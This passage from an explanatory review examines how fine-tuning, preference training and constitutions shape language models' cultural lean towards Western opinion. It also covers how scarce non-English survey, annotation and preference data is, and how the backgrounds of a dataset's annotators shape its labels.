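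To compare countries on the same questions, the researchers used the 245 questions in GlobalOpinionQA that pollsters had asked in each of seven countries: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They then calculated how much closer each model was to American opinion than to opinion in each of the other six.

Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion before fine-tuning, but its chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Fine-tuning also increased the model's lean toward American over Jordanian opinion from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and over Chinese opinion from 1.4 to 3.1. Mistral and the models fine-tuned from it showed the same pattern, including the switch from Nigeria to the United States. Fine-tuning did not significantly change the gap between the United States and Germany, Australia or Brazil.

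These results suggest that fine-tuning moves models towards a group of countries that includes much of the West, not just the United States. But the shifts are small, and the reversal for Nigeria is based on two base models. The reversal also doesn't show that the base models had learned Nigerian opinions. A base model may not respond to the question as multiple choice, and may spread its probability fairly evenly over the answer letters. It would then be closest to whichever public is most evenly divided. Fine-tuning would remove that similarity even if it taught the model nothing about American views.

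Mor-Lan and colleagues found a similar shift when they tested which country's facts a model defaults to. They compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, giving both the same three solved examples to show the base models what an answer should look like. In every model family, the fine-tuned version included the American answer to non-English questions more often than the base model did.

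They think this happens because fine-tuned models try to be helpful by listing several possible answers. A Korean who asks for their international phone code may get South Korea's, followed by those of the United States and Japan. Models whose lists grew more with fine-tuning also included the American answer more often, with a correlation of 0.95. Longer lists can't directly explain the survey results, because there a model has to choose one option. But larger models had a stronger American default than smaller ones even before fine-tuning, which suggests that some of the default comes from pre-training.

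### Example replies or preferences

Ryan and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with that of Durmus and colleagues, who saw no strong effect from varying the amount of preference training.

Both findings could be right if most of the change happens earlier, when the model learns from example replies. Ryan and colleagues compared base models with finished ones, so their results include that step. A shift of a few percentage points would also be hard to see on the Anthropic researchers' shaded world maps.

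Another experiment by Ryan and colleagues supports this explanation, though it tested comprehension rather than opinions. They gave the models transcripts of a game in which one player hints at a secret word, and asked the models to guess it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The Mistral base model was right about 8% of the time for all three groups. Training on one set of example replies raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for Americans, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Preference training then changed the results much less.

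The example replies were overwhelmingly in English. In UltraChat, the set used for one of the models, 99.9% were in English. Another set, made for a model called Tülu 2, was meant to be in English, but only 86.9% of it was. The rest probably helped Tülu answer questions in many other languages, but the model still moved towards American opinion and away from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion. A small share of examples in other languages therefore seems to improve a model's language skills without removing the lean.

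A finished model doesn't always pick up the slant in its preference training. To train the chat model Starling, its developers first built a reward model, which scores replies by how much a judge would probably like them. Ryan and colleagues gave this reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking of the countries closely matched how favourably Americans rated them in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93 across the countries in both lists.

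But Starling's own ranking had little in common with the reward model's and was much closer to those of other models built on Mistral. The researchers conclude that on topics that don't come up during preference training, a reward model has little influence and the language model keeps what it learned from the text it was first trained on. The finding concerns a model's opinions about countries, such as whether Canada is pleasant, not whether the model shares Canadians' opinions.

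GPT-4 supplied the preferences used to train three of the four chat models in these experiments, and only Llama 2 Chat was trained on human ones. Any lean in GPT-4's judgements could therefore have passed to models made by other developers.

Ryan and colleagues didn't train any models, so they could not change one dataset while keeping everything else the same. Their results show when models changed, but not which examples or judgements caused the changes.

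### The preference for Japan

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues looked more closely at the separate steps. They wrote 1,320 open questions about cultural subjects, from family life to film industries, and translated them into 24 languages. No question named a country. A typical prompt asked what values shape family life "in region/place" and told the model to choose the place. Another model then recorded which countries each answer mentioned, and was right in 98% of the 264 cases the researchers checked by hand.

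The eight models tested, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek, usually chose a country where the language of the question is official. When they chose another country, they named Japan most often. Japan came first for five of the eight models and tied with the United States for Gemini. Even in English, the models mentioned Japan more often than the United States (2,893 times versus 2,028).

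In languages with less text to learn from, the models tended to name fewer countries and stay closer to the speakers' home, rather than default to the United States. In Assamese, which accounts for 0.0025% of the pages in Common Crawl, 83% of answers were about countries where the language is official, which for this study meant India. In English, the figure was 31%.

To see when the preference for Japan appears, the researchers tested OLMo, a family of open models whose developers release a version from each stage of training. The table shows how often each version mentioned Japan and the United States when answering the 1,320 English questions.

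| Model | Japan: base | Japan: after example replies | Japan: finished | US: base | US: after example replies | US: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 64 | 130 | 163 | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 61 | 361 | 221 | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 35 | 395 | 478 | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 35 | 453 | 386 | 186 | 213 | 289 |

The Western lean grows most after training on example replies. Later training sometimes reduces it a little, but never restores the base model's pattern. This fits the view that the example replies matter more than the preference data.

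The evidence is stronger for Japan than for the United States. The OLMo-3 base model gave no usable answer to 608 of the questions, compared with 85 for the 7B version trained on example replies, so every country's count was likely to rise somewhat. Per 100 usable answers, mentions of the United States fell from 26 to 17, while mentions of Japan rose from 5 to 32.

The same is true of eight other open models that the researchers compared before and after fine-tuning. They report that fine-tuning increased the concentration on both countries, but their counts show that mentions of Japan rose in all eight models and mentions of the United States rose in only four. Adjusted for unanswered questions, the average rate for the United States hardly changed, from 28 to 26 mentions per 100 answers, while the rate for Japan nearly doubled, from 14 to 26.

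Fine-tuning seems to concentrate the answers on a few prominent countries, which differ somewhat between developers, so "Western" is a poor label for this pattern. On average, the fine-tuned models mentioned France and Germany less than half as often as the base models did, and India about a third less often. The three Qwen models, which are Chinese, mentioned China much more often and the United States less.

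But a model can use Japan as an example without sharing Japanese opinions. When asked to pick a place and describe its culture, it may choose Japan because people often write about Japanese culture as distinctive. That choice could even reflect an outsider's view of Japan. The label "Western" still fits the survey results better than these choices, because the models' survey answers resemble those of people in many Western countries. The researchers don't know what in the example replies causes the preference for Japan, and they compared the training stages only in English.

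### A constitution written in the West

Anthropic trains its models using a set of written principles that it calls a constitution. Unlike web text or thousands of preference labels, the constitution is short enough for anyone to read. Under some of its principles, the model should choose the reply that is least discriminatory or most supportive of equality. A model that always chooses the "most" or "least" of something could end up with more extreme views than the people who wrote the principles.

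*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with people in 90 countries on 55 items from the World Values Survey. Countries disagree widely on most of these items, which cover topics like religion, gender and political authority. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of people in Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Pakistan and Libya came last, below 0.30.

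On 31 of the 47 items that allowed a reliable comparison, Claude's answer fell outside the range of national averages. It gave homosexuality the maximum rating of 10, while the most accepting country averaged 9.02. It gave the death penalty a 1, while the lowest national average was 1.67. Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds, but many individuals hold them, since a country can average 9.02 only if many of its people answer 9 or 10. Claude's answer on income equality is harder to dismiss this way, because it chose 2 on a ten-point scale and national averages ran from 4.37 to 9.37.

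Pourdavood also rewrote the items as requests for advice. In one, a father from a traditional family asks what to do after his son comes out as gay. Adding a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" changed the position implied by the advice in only a quarter of cases, and 60% of those changes were towards opinion in the country named. Claude adjusted its tone more than its position. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored the advice, in separate runs, though a person who rescored 40 replies mostly agreed with its scores.

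None of this shows that the constitution causes the Western lean. When Pourdavood removed the instructions that preceded each survey question, Claude refused to answer more often (44.4% of the time, up from 14.9%), but the views it did give were almost the same. This suggests that the views come from training, but it doesn't show which part of training produces them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave very similar answers, but Anthropic makes both models, so they probably share much of their training.

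To isolate the constitution's effect, researchers would need to train the same model with different principles. Pourdavood cites an experiment that came close. About 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution, and the model trained on it showed less bias on some measures than one trained on Anthropic's own version. Because all the participants were American, the experiment couldn't show how a constitution written in Lagos or Jakarta would affect a model.

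Models without Anthropic's constitution also give very permissive answers. The ten American, European and Chinese models discussed earlier gave homosexuality nearly the maximum rating when answering for the United States. A constitution may strengthen the lean, but a model can evidently give extreme answers on this subject without one.

### Chinese and American developers

China's government requires the country's language models to uphold socialist values, and Chinese companies choose their own training data. If a model's values depended mainly on where its developer is based, Chinese and American models should differ clearly.

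Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten Chinese and ten American models. They used 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts like divorce and tax cheating are justifiable, and the 36-statement questionnaire on moral concerns that Zewail and colleagues had used. They compared the models' answers with those of about 5,200 Chinese and American people on the survey and about 1,000 on the questionnaire. For each comparison, they questioned the models in the language of the people they were being compared with.

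Some people and models give higher ratings to everything, so the researchers adjusted for this before comparing which items each respondent rated higher or lower than the rest. On both tests, American and Chinese models were closer to Americans than to Chinese people. On the survey questions, the Chinese models had a slightly smaller American lean, but the difference was only a tenth of the size of the lean itself. On the moral questionnaire, the two groups of models did not clearly differ. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese reduced the lean only a little.

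The survey is better evidence than the moral questionnaire. On the questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese respondents, so a model's being closer to Americans doesn't mean much by itself. The researchers checked for this and found that every model leaned considerably more American than the Chinese average did. On the survey, however, five models refused to answer some items, which left 15 in the main comparison.

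Kan, He and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in a four-page workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*. They found that Western models consistently put values like autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured harmony, and they attribute the difference to both pre-training and human feedback. An earlier comparison by Xuelin Liu and others, which Haslett and colleagues discuss, similarly found individualist values in two American models and collectivist values in two Chinese models. Its only human respondents were 30 Chinese university students, who stood in for Westerners.

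The results are compatible because one compares models with each other and the other compares models with people. Suppose Chinese people rate harmony's importance at 9 out of 10 and Americans rate it at 4, while Chinese models rate it at 6 and American models at 5. The Chinese models then value harmony more than the American models do, but are still closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The small difference that Haslett and colleagues found on the survey questions is in the same direction. The tests also cover different values, since neither questionnaire they used measures harmony directly.

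The comparison with people is more useful for understanding the Western lean, because a difference between two groups of models doesn't show which public either group resembles. But Haslett and colleagues had only Chinese and American respondents, so they can't show that the lean is specifically American. The same models might be even closer to Germans or Swedes than to Americans, as Claude was in Pourdavood's study.

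Removing the statements about care for others from the moral questionnaire reduced the American lean by about a third, more than removing any other group. Americans and the models rated these statements highest, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Developers commonly train models to avoid causing harm, which could make the models agree strongly with statements about protecting people from suffering. On the survey, no single question accounted for much of the gap, but the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents, and less accepting of parents hitting their children.

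Haslett and colleagues suggest that Chinese models may also have learned from American ones. Developers can train a model cheaply on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Because companies keep most of their training data secret, outsiders can't tell how much distillation contributes to the lean. It could spread the lean between countries even if developers used less English web text, but it wouldn't explain how the original models acquired the lean.

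## How much opinion data exists outside English?

To correct the Western lean, developers need records of what people elsewhere think, and some kinds are much easier to find than others. Opinion surveys, usually conducted in local languages, already cover countries where most of the world's people live. Labels for subjective judgements, such as whether a remark is offensive, are scarcer outside English, especially labels with information about the annotators. Public preference data in other languages is scarcer still.

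Surveys can't easily replace the other two. A survey can show what share of Egyptians think divorce is justifiable, which is enough to check a model's answer to the same question. But a model would learn little from it about how to advise an Egyptian woman who is thinking of leaving her husband. To teach it that, developers would need people in Egypt to judge actual replies.

### What the surveys cover

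Wave 7 of the World Values Survey covers more than 60 countries and territories, and Pew surveys about two dozen countries in a typical year. Four regional projects, often called barometers, add many countries that Pew rarely surveys.

| Survey | First year | Coverage | Main interview languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrobarometer | 1999 | Nearly 40 African countries in recent rounds | Official languages and many African ones, such as Hausa and Swahili |
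| Arab Barometer | 2006 | More than a dozen countries in the Middle East and North Africa, though fewer in some waves | Arabic |
| Latinobarómetro | 1995 | 18 Latin American countries | Spanish and Portuguese |
| Asian Barometer | 2001 | More than a dozen countries and territories, mostly in East and Southeast Asia | The main languages of each place |

The barometers' questions are mostly about democracy, government, corruption and the economy. Fewer cover family, religion and sexuality, where the evidence for the Western lean is strongest, so the World Values Survey remains the main source on those subjects.

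Researchers can usually download the answers to such surveys easily. A single file often holds the answers from every country, each stored as a number and explained in an English codebook. The wording that people heard is in separate questionnaires, one for each country and often one for each language. To put those questions to a model, researchers have to find each questionnaire, match its questions to the codes in the main file, and copy out the text.

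This is tedious but possible for the World Values Survey, and Liu and colleagues did it for eight languages. It would be much harder for GlobalOpinionQA, because most of its questions come from many separate Pew surveys. Durmus and colleagues had to rely on machine translation, and the published dataset has the questions only in English, even though people answered them in dozens of languages.

### Does a question mean the same thing in two countries?

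Even a perfect translation doesn't guarantee that two publics are answering the same question. Asked whether most people can be trusted, respondents in one country may think of their neighbours, and those in another may think of strangers. Survey researchers use the term measurement invariance for the condition that a question works the same way in every group. A common test starts from a simple model of how a person answers:

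x = τ + λη + ε

The person's answer is x, and η is the underlying attitude, such as how religious they are. λ is how strongly the answer reflects the attitude, τ is the expected answer when the attitude is zero, and ε covers everything else, including chance. Researchers fit this model to several questions about the same attitude in each country. If each question's λ is the same in every country, they can compare how the attitude relates to things like age or income across countries. To compare national averages of the attitude, they also need each question's τ to be the same.

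Suppose people in two countries are equally religious, with an average η of 4, and λ is 1 in both. If τ is 1 in the first country and 3 in the second, perhaps because people in the second prefer the high end of any scale, the average answers will be 5 and 7. A model that answers 7 will seem to match the second country perfectly and the first poorly, even though the two are equally religious.

Similarity scores and positions on the cultural map compare countries' average answers or shares of answers, so they rely on the stricter condition. Researchers can't test that condition with a single question, because a different attitude and a different τ would produce the same change in the answers. However, GlobalOpinionQA scores each question separately.

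A language model is in effect another group of respondents, and the questions may work differently for it too. Libovický's finding that models' answers are more tightly linked than people's is one sign of this. Such differences are unlikely to fully explain the largest gaps. For example, different habits in using the scale can account for only part of the six-point gap between Iranians' ratings of homosexuality and the ratings models give for Iran. But a half-point gap between two countries may not reflect any difference in their values.

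### Datasets that record who the annotators were

The best available inventory of datasets on subjective judgements is a table in *Beyond Consensus*, a review by Xu and Jurgens (2026). It covers 24 datasets that keep each annotator's own label and report something about the annotators. The table lists 18 of the 24 as English-only.

Two of the other six probably belong with them. The table lists *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) as multilingual, covering 21 countries, but all of its 4,554 comments came from English datasets, and its annotators had to report a high level of English. The table also lists *iNews* (Hu and Collier, 2025) as multilingual, but it consists of Facebook posts from major British news outlets, rated by 291 people in the UK. Hu and Collier call it multimodal, because the posts combine text and pictures, and that word is easy to confuse with "multilingual".

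With those two moved, 20 of the 24 datasets are in English only. PRISM, which is in English, and Community Alignment, which covers five languages, contain preferences between chatbot replies rather than labels. Only three of the 22 label datasets include a language other than English.

Some English-only datasets include annotators from outside the West. D3CODE has annotators from 21 countries, one dataset of hate speech labels includes annotators from Singapore and South Africa, and NLPositionality drew participants from around the world. Researchers have had more success recruiting annotators in different countries than providing text in those annotators' own languages. An Egyptian who reads English well enough to judge an American insult is probably not typical of Egyptians, and may judge it differently from an insult in Arabic.

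Xu and Jurgens concentrated on prominent publications and didn't try to list every dataset, so others surely exist. Many more datasets have labels but no record of who assigned them. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a set of 5,240 Arabic and Urdu tweets, another of 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, and collections in Hindi and Nepali. A developer can start from data like this to build a filter for abuse in Urdu, but it is much less useful for finding out whether Urdu speakers disagree about what counts as abuse.

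Some dataset makers have deliberately removed disagreement between annotators. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) describes an early Indonesian dataset of 713 tweets about the 2017 election for governor of Jakarta. Three students of different religions, ethnic backgrounds and genders labelled each tweet as hate speech or not. The makers then dropped every tweet on which the three disagreed, which removed the cases where the students' backgrounds might have affected their labels.

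### Arabic, Indonesian and nine languages of irony

The three label datasets that do go beyond English differ greatly in size.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Language | Size | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArMIS | Misogyny | Arabic | 964 tweets | 3 |
| IndoToxic2024 | Hate speech and types of toxicity | Indonesian | 43,692 entries | 19 |
| MultiPICo | Irony | Nine, including English | 18,778 short exchanges | 506 |

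*ArMIS*, the smallest of these datasets, contains 964 tweets collected during a heated debate in Saudi Arabia about reforms that gave women more freedom (Almanea and Poesio, 2022). Three people labelled each tweet as misogynistic or not: a woman who described her religious beliefs as liberal, a woman who called hers moderate, and a man who called his conservative.

The liberal woman found 32% of the tweets misogynistic, the conservative man 44% and the moderate woman 46%. Agreement was lowest between the liberal woman and the conservative man, with a kappa of 0.444, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two women's totals differed significantly, but the moderate woman's and the conservative man's did not. Almanea and Poesio concluded that belief predicted the labels better than gender did.

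Three people can't settle that, since they differed in many ways besides belief and gender. The researchers therefore asked 32 others to label 11 especially controversial tweets. Belief again made a significant difference, but in the opposite direction. Liberals chose "misogynistic" 80% of the time, moderates 72% and conservatives 39%, whereas in the main dataset the liberal had used the label least. The tweets weren't typical, and only three of the 32 were conservatives, all of them men. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to treat the main dataset's one liberal annotator, a woman, as representative of liberals, or to train a model on her labels to imitate a "liberal view" of misogyny.

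IndoToxic2024, by Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues, focuses on texts about vulnerable groups around Indonesia's 2024 presidential election. It records each annotator's age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity, disability, LGBTQ+ status and vote for president, so users can check whether, for example, supporters of different candidates read the same post differently. But the dataset has only 19 annotators for its 43,692 entries, and some combinations of religion and ethnicity can have only one or two people. By comparison, the World Values Survey interviews at least 1,200 people in a country to estimate its average opinion.

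MultiPICo, which Casola, Frenda and colleagues published in 2024, has the widest range of languages. Annotators read a post and a reply from Twitter or Reddit and decided whether the reply was ironic. The languages are Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Besides English, six of the nine are Western European in origin. The dataset has 506 annotators, an average of about 56 per language, and includes their age, gender, ethnicity, country and employment status.

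Judgements of irony are subjective, but they have little to do with the subjects on which models lean Western. Training a model on MultiPICo could teach it how Hindi speakers recognise a sarcastic reply, but would probably not change its answers about divorce. ArMIS is more relevant because it deals with what is acceptable to say about women. None of the three datasets includes annotators' opinions on duty to parents, marriage or faith.

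### English tools and English data

New non-English datasets haven't yet changed what researchers use. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues compared 15 perspectivist algorithms, which try to predict each annotator's own label instead of the majority's. They assembled 46 datasets, which they believe is the largest collection of its kind, and all 46 are in English.

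Their main reason was that two of the algorithms depend on text encoders, programs that turn sentences into numbers, and those encoders were built for English. From a 2023 competition with four datasets, they took the three in English and left out ArMIS. They left out MultiPICo because its examples consist of a post and a reply, while the algorithms were designed for a single piece of text.

Lowmanstone and colleagues found in their comparison that the algorithms make larger errors for annotators who often disagree with others, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to use them to represent minority opinion. The comparison can't show whether the problem is better or worse in Arabic or Indonesian, where the algorithms would also have less text to learn from.

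### Preferences from 75 countries, in English

The largest effort to collect preferences from many countries is PRISM, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024). About 1,500 participants, born in or living in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics but were encouraged to discuss values and controversial issues. At the start of each conversation, they scored replies from up to four models. They also answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot.

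This is much closer to what developers need than a survey, because participants scored several replies to a question they cared about, showing which they preferred. But the conversations were in English. A Kenyan participant's scores reflect the preferences of someone comfortable discussing politics with a chatbot in English, and they can't show what that person would have wanted from a reply in Swahili.

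The number of countries in PRISM also makes its data look broader than it is. An even spread would give 20 participants per country, but the researchers recruited samples meant to represent the United States and the United Kingdom, and many other countries have only a handful of participants. PRISM can show that people with different backgrounds want different things from a model, but it has too few participants from Kenya or Indonesia to show what people there want.

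Companies may hold much more preference data in other languages than is public, since they can record which replies their users like. Outsiders can't examine this data, so they can't tell whether training on it would correct the models' Western lean.

### Translating what already exists in English

Translation is a quick way to get data in another language, and multilingual benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities) have relied on it heavily. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 recent benchmarks, made up of 242 datasets in 219 languages. When each language version of a dataset was counted separately, 56% of the versions were translated from English, 36% were written in the language itself, and 8% were partly adapted.

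The share of original writing was highest for sub-Saharan Africa, where local groups of researchers have built datasets from scratch. Europe and East Asia relied most on translation, so the amount of text online in a language is a poor predictor of how its benchmarks were made. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge or skill, and few include judgements like those in ArMIS. Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 dataset versions that dealt with safety or toxicity, nearly all in languages that already have plenty of data. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks gave any information about the annotators' backgrounds.

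*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, examined 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks weren't translated at all. This figure isn't directly comparable with the newer review's figure for translation, because a test translated into 30 languages counts once in the earlier study and 30 times in the newer one. Both results can be true if most benchmarks are original work in one or a few languages, and a smaller number of translated ones cover many languages each.

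Wu and colleagues also tested whether translated benchmarks rank models the way people do. They ranked 30 models by their scores on several benchmarks and compared each ranking with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. In Chinese, a well-known American exam-style test had a correlation of 0.473 when translated by machine and 0.487 when translated by people. A similar test made from real Chinese exams had a correlation of 0.682.

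This is one comparison in one language, and with 30 models a gap of 0.2 could partly be chance, though it is often cited as proof that translated tests don't work. But in the same study, a set of science questions translated into Chinese by Google Translate reached a correlation of 0.818, higher than the original Chinese exams. Translation seems to do little harm when the subject is the same everywhere, and more when the questions depend on where people live. Better translators barely help, as human translation improved the correlation by only 0.014.

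Translating opinion data into another language does not capture the opinions of that language's speakers. A physics question has the same correct answer after an accurate translation, but the answer to an opinion question is what a particular group of people said when they read particular words. If a developer translates an English remark into Arabic and keeps the label "offensive", the label still records how English readers reacted to the English remark. Arabic speakers may find the Arabic version harmless, or much more offensive. Similarly, if a developer translates two replies from a preference dataset into Hindi, the recorded choice is still the one an American made between the original replies.

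Translating an English dataset also leaves out things people don't say in English. One of the most common words in ArMIS is "deficient", from the insult that women are deficient in mind and religion. Almanea and Poesio report that an earlier dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets required adding a category to a scheme first used for European languages, because some of the abuse asked God to harm a woman. A translated English dataset would contain few examples of either kind of abuse.

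### Why there is so little

Paying annotators can be cheap, so cost alone may not explain the shortage of non-English opinion data. Hu and Collier paid 291 British annotators £8.58 each for about 45 minutes' work, or roughly £2,500 in total for some 15,000 sets of ratings, before any recruitment platform fees. Wu and colleagues estimated that all the benchmarks in their study cost more than $11 million, on the rough assumption of ten cents per example, which is a small sum for the AI industry.

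Costs rise quickly when a dataset has to represent several groups. Someone who believes each comment has one right answer needs only one label per comment. Davani and colleagues wanted at least three labels from each of eight regions, so they needed at least 24 per comment and more than 100,000 in total. If they had also wanted comments written in each region's own languages, they would have needed people to collect texts, write instructions and check the work in all of those languages.

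Finding participants can be harder than paying them. Researchers mostly recruit through online platforms, whose members are younger than the general public and more numerous in some countries than others. Davani and colleagues aimed for at least 100 participants per country but couldn't find that many in South Korea or Qatar. They also wanted at least 15% of each region's participants to be 50 or older, but reached only 10% in sub-Saharan Africa and 13% in Latin America. Participants also had to know English, which probably made the pool of eligible people even smaller, though it spared the researchers from running the study in a dozen languages.

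Research habits also favor English. Davani and colleagues chose English partly to reproduce the usual conditions of annotation work, in which people often label English text whatever their first language. Researchers also want to compare new methods with older ones, which were built for English. Wu and colleagues describe a cycle that affects languages with little text online. Models do badly in these languages, so researchers prefer others in which they can show an improvement more easily, and the gap widens. Five countries (China, India, Germany, the UK and the United States) produced at least 40% of the benchmarks in their study.

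The last obstacle is the risk to annotators, which more money wouldn't remove. To find out whether religious and secular people judge a remark differently, researchers have to ask annotators about their religion. In some countries, people can lose their job or freedom for answering honestly about their faith, politics or sexuality. Davani and colleagues let participants describe themselves as non-binary but set recruitment quotas only for men and women, because collecting such information isn't safe in many countries. European data protection law also places special limits on using data about religion, political opinions and sexual orientation.

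Removing names doesn't fully protect annotators when the group is small. If a dataset lists the religion, ethnicity, disability, sexuality and vote of each of its 19 annotators, a colleague may be able to identify one of them. The makers can publish less detail, but then users can no longer see whose judgement they are training a model on. Recruiting more annotators would make each one harder to identify, but they are often hardest to find in the countries where the risk is greatest.

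## Why does it matter who builds and labels a dataset?

A team that wants to fill the gap in non-English data has to decide where to find texts, what to ask about them, whom to ask, and what to do when people disagree. Most people make these decisions in whatever way seems natural to them, which depends partly on where they come from. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) study this influence in *NLPositionality*. A person's positionality is the set of perspectives they hold because of their identity, background and experience, including their nationality, gender, political views and life history.

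When applied to datasets and models, which have no experiences, "positionality" describes a pattern of agreement. A dataset's positionality depends on which people would have given its texts the same labels, and a model's depends on which people agree with its predictions.

Santy and colleagues illustrate the idea with "presstitute", an Indian insult that joins "press" and "prostitute" and accuses journalists of selling their coverage. An American team building a filter for toxic comments would probably start with American comments in English. If none of them contain the word, no annotator will judge it, and the filter may let it through. This can happen even if nobody on the team dislikes Indians. The researchers call the result a design bias, as distinct from a social bias such as a stereotype that a model learns from its training text. The example is hypothetical, and they didn't test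 whether any real filter misses the word.

### The choices behind one dataset

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday behaviour, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", to teach models about social norms. It describes the process in enough detail to show where a particular point of view can enter a dataset.

Social Chemistry 101 began with 104,000 situations for people to write rules about. About 62,000 were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another 12,000 came from Dear Abby, an American advice column, and the rest from a collection of short everyday stories. Such sources contain many quarrels between roommates but probably few over dowries.

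Everything was in English, which excluded anyone who would describe their problems in another language. The language of a task can also affect what counts as a mistake. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites Venezuelan workers who seemed to mislabel images because some Spanish words covered slightly different objects from their English translations.

Workers were asked to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to pair a judgement with an action and cover more than one situation. These requirements suit norms that apply to everyone, such as not stealing, better than norms that depend on who is older or who is the guest.

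Workers then labelled each rule on 12 attributes. One was whether the action is legal, and the answer depends on which country the worker has in mind. Another was how many people would probably agree with the rule, and a worker in Ohio is unlikely to have been thinking of people in Jakarta.

Forbes and colleagues recruited the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. According to Santy and colleagues, most were white, female, American, college-educated and in their thirties.

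The last choice is usually how to merge labels from different people, but most rules in this dataset have only one person's judgement, because there are 365,000 sets of labels for 292,000 rules. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) explains that a subset of 400 rules has labels from 50 people each.

Forbes and colleagues wrote that the dataset covers the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America, and it may cover them well. Using it as a record of social norms in general is a problem, because a rule is labeled "bad" with no indication that this is one American's judgment.

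### Volunteers from 87 countries

To find out whose judgements such labels match, Santy and colleagues asked new people to judge the same texts. They took 300 items each from Social Chemistry and Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, favouring items that people were likely to disagree about. They put these on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. Here, volunteers could see how their answers compared with those of an AI system and of people like them. 1,096 people from 87 countries gave 16,299 judgements.

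The researchers grouped the volunteers by where they had lived longest, averaged each group's ratings of each item, and correlated the averages with the dataset's labels. The table gives the results for Social Chemistry, with the number of judgements per item worked out from the totals.

| Where volunteers had lived longest | Judgements | Judgements per item | Correlation with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
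| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 27.6 | 0.76 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset leans towards Western, and especially English-speaking, people. The order of the groups only partly supports this, because Confucian countries, which on the cultural map include China and Japan, are almost level with English-speaking ones and well ahead of Protestant Europe.

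The size of the groups is a more serious problem. The English-speaking figure compares the labels with the average of about 28 people per item, and the African-Islamic figure compares them with about one. Averages are steadier than single answers, so they correlate more strongly with almost anything. A standard formula estimates the reliability R of an average of k people from α, a measure of how well individuals in the group agree:

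R = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

A correlation shrinks in proportion to the square root of R. For the English-speaking volunteers, α was 0.51, so R is about 0.97 with 28 people and 0.51 with one. If only one of them had judged each item, their correlation would have been roughly 0.76 × √(0.51 / 0.97), or 0.55, almost the same as the African-Islamic figure of 0.54. The calculation is approximate, but group size alone could explain the most striking contrast in the table. The Latin American correlation was not statistically significant.

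The comparison by native language is more reliable, because volunteers whose first language wasn't English gave about seven judgements per item. Their correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.76 for native speakers. The native speakers' figure would still be about 0.73 with only seven judgements per item. But every item was in English, so some of the remaining gap may come from misunderstandings rather than different norms.

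For Dynahate, the correlation was 0.70 for volunteers from English-speaking countries and no higher than 0.47 for any other group, with the same imbalance in the number of volunteers. Santy and colleagues also suggest that datasets tend to match people who resemble their original annotators. Social Chemistry doesn't quite fit this pattern on age. It matched volunteers in their twenties (0.74) better than those in their thirties (0.66), though far fewer people in their thirties took part.

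### Hate speech in five countries

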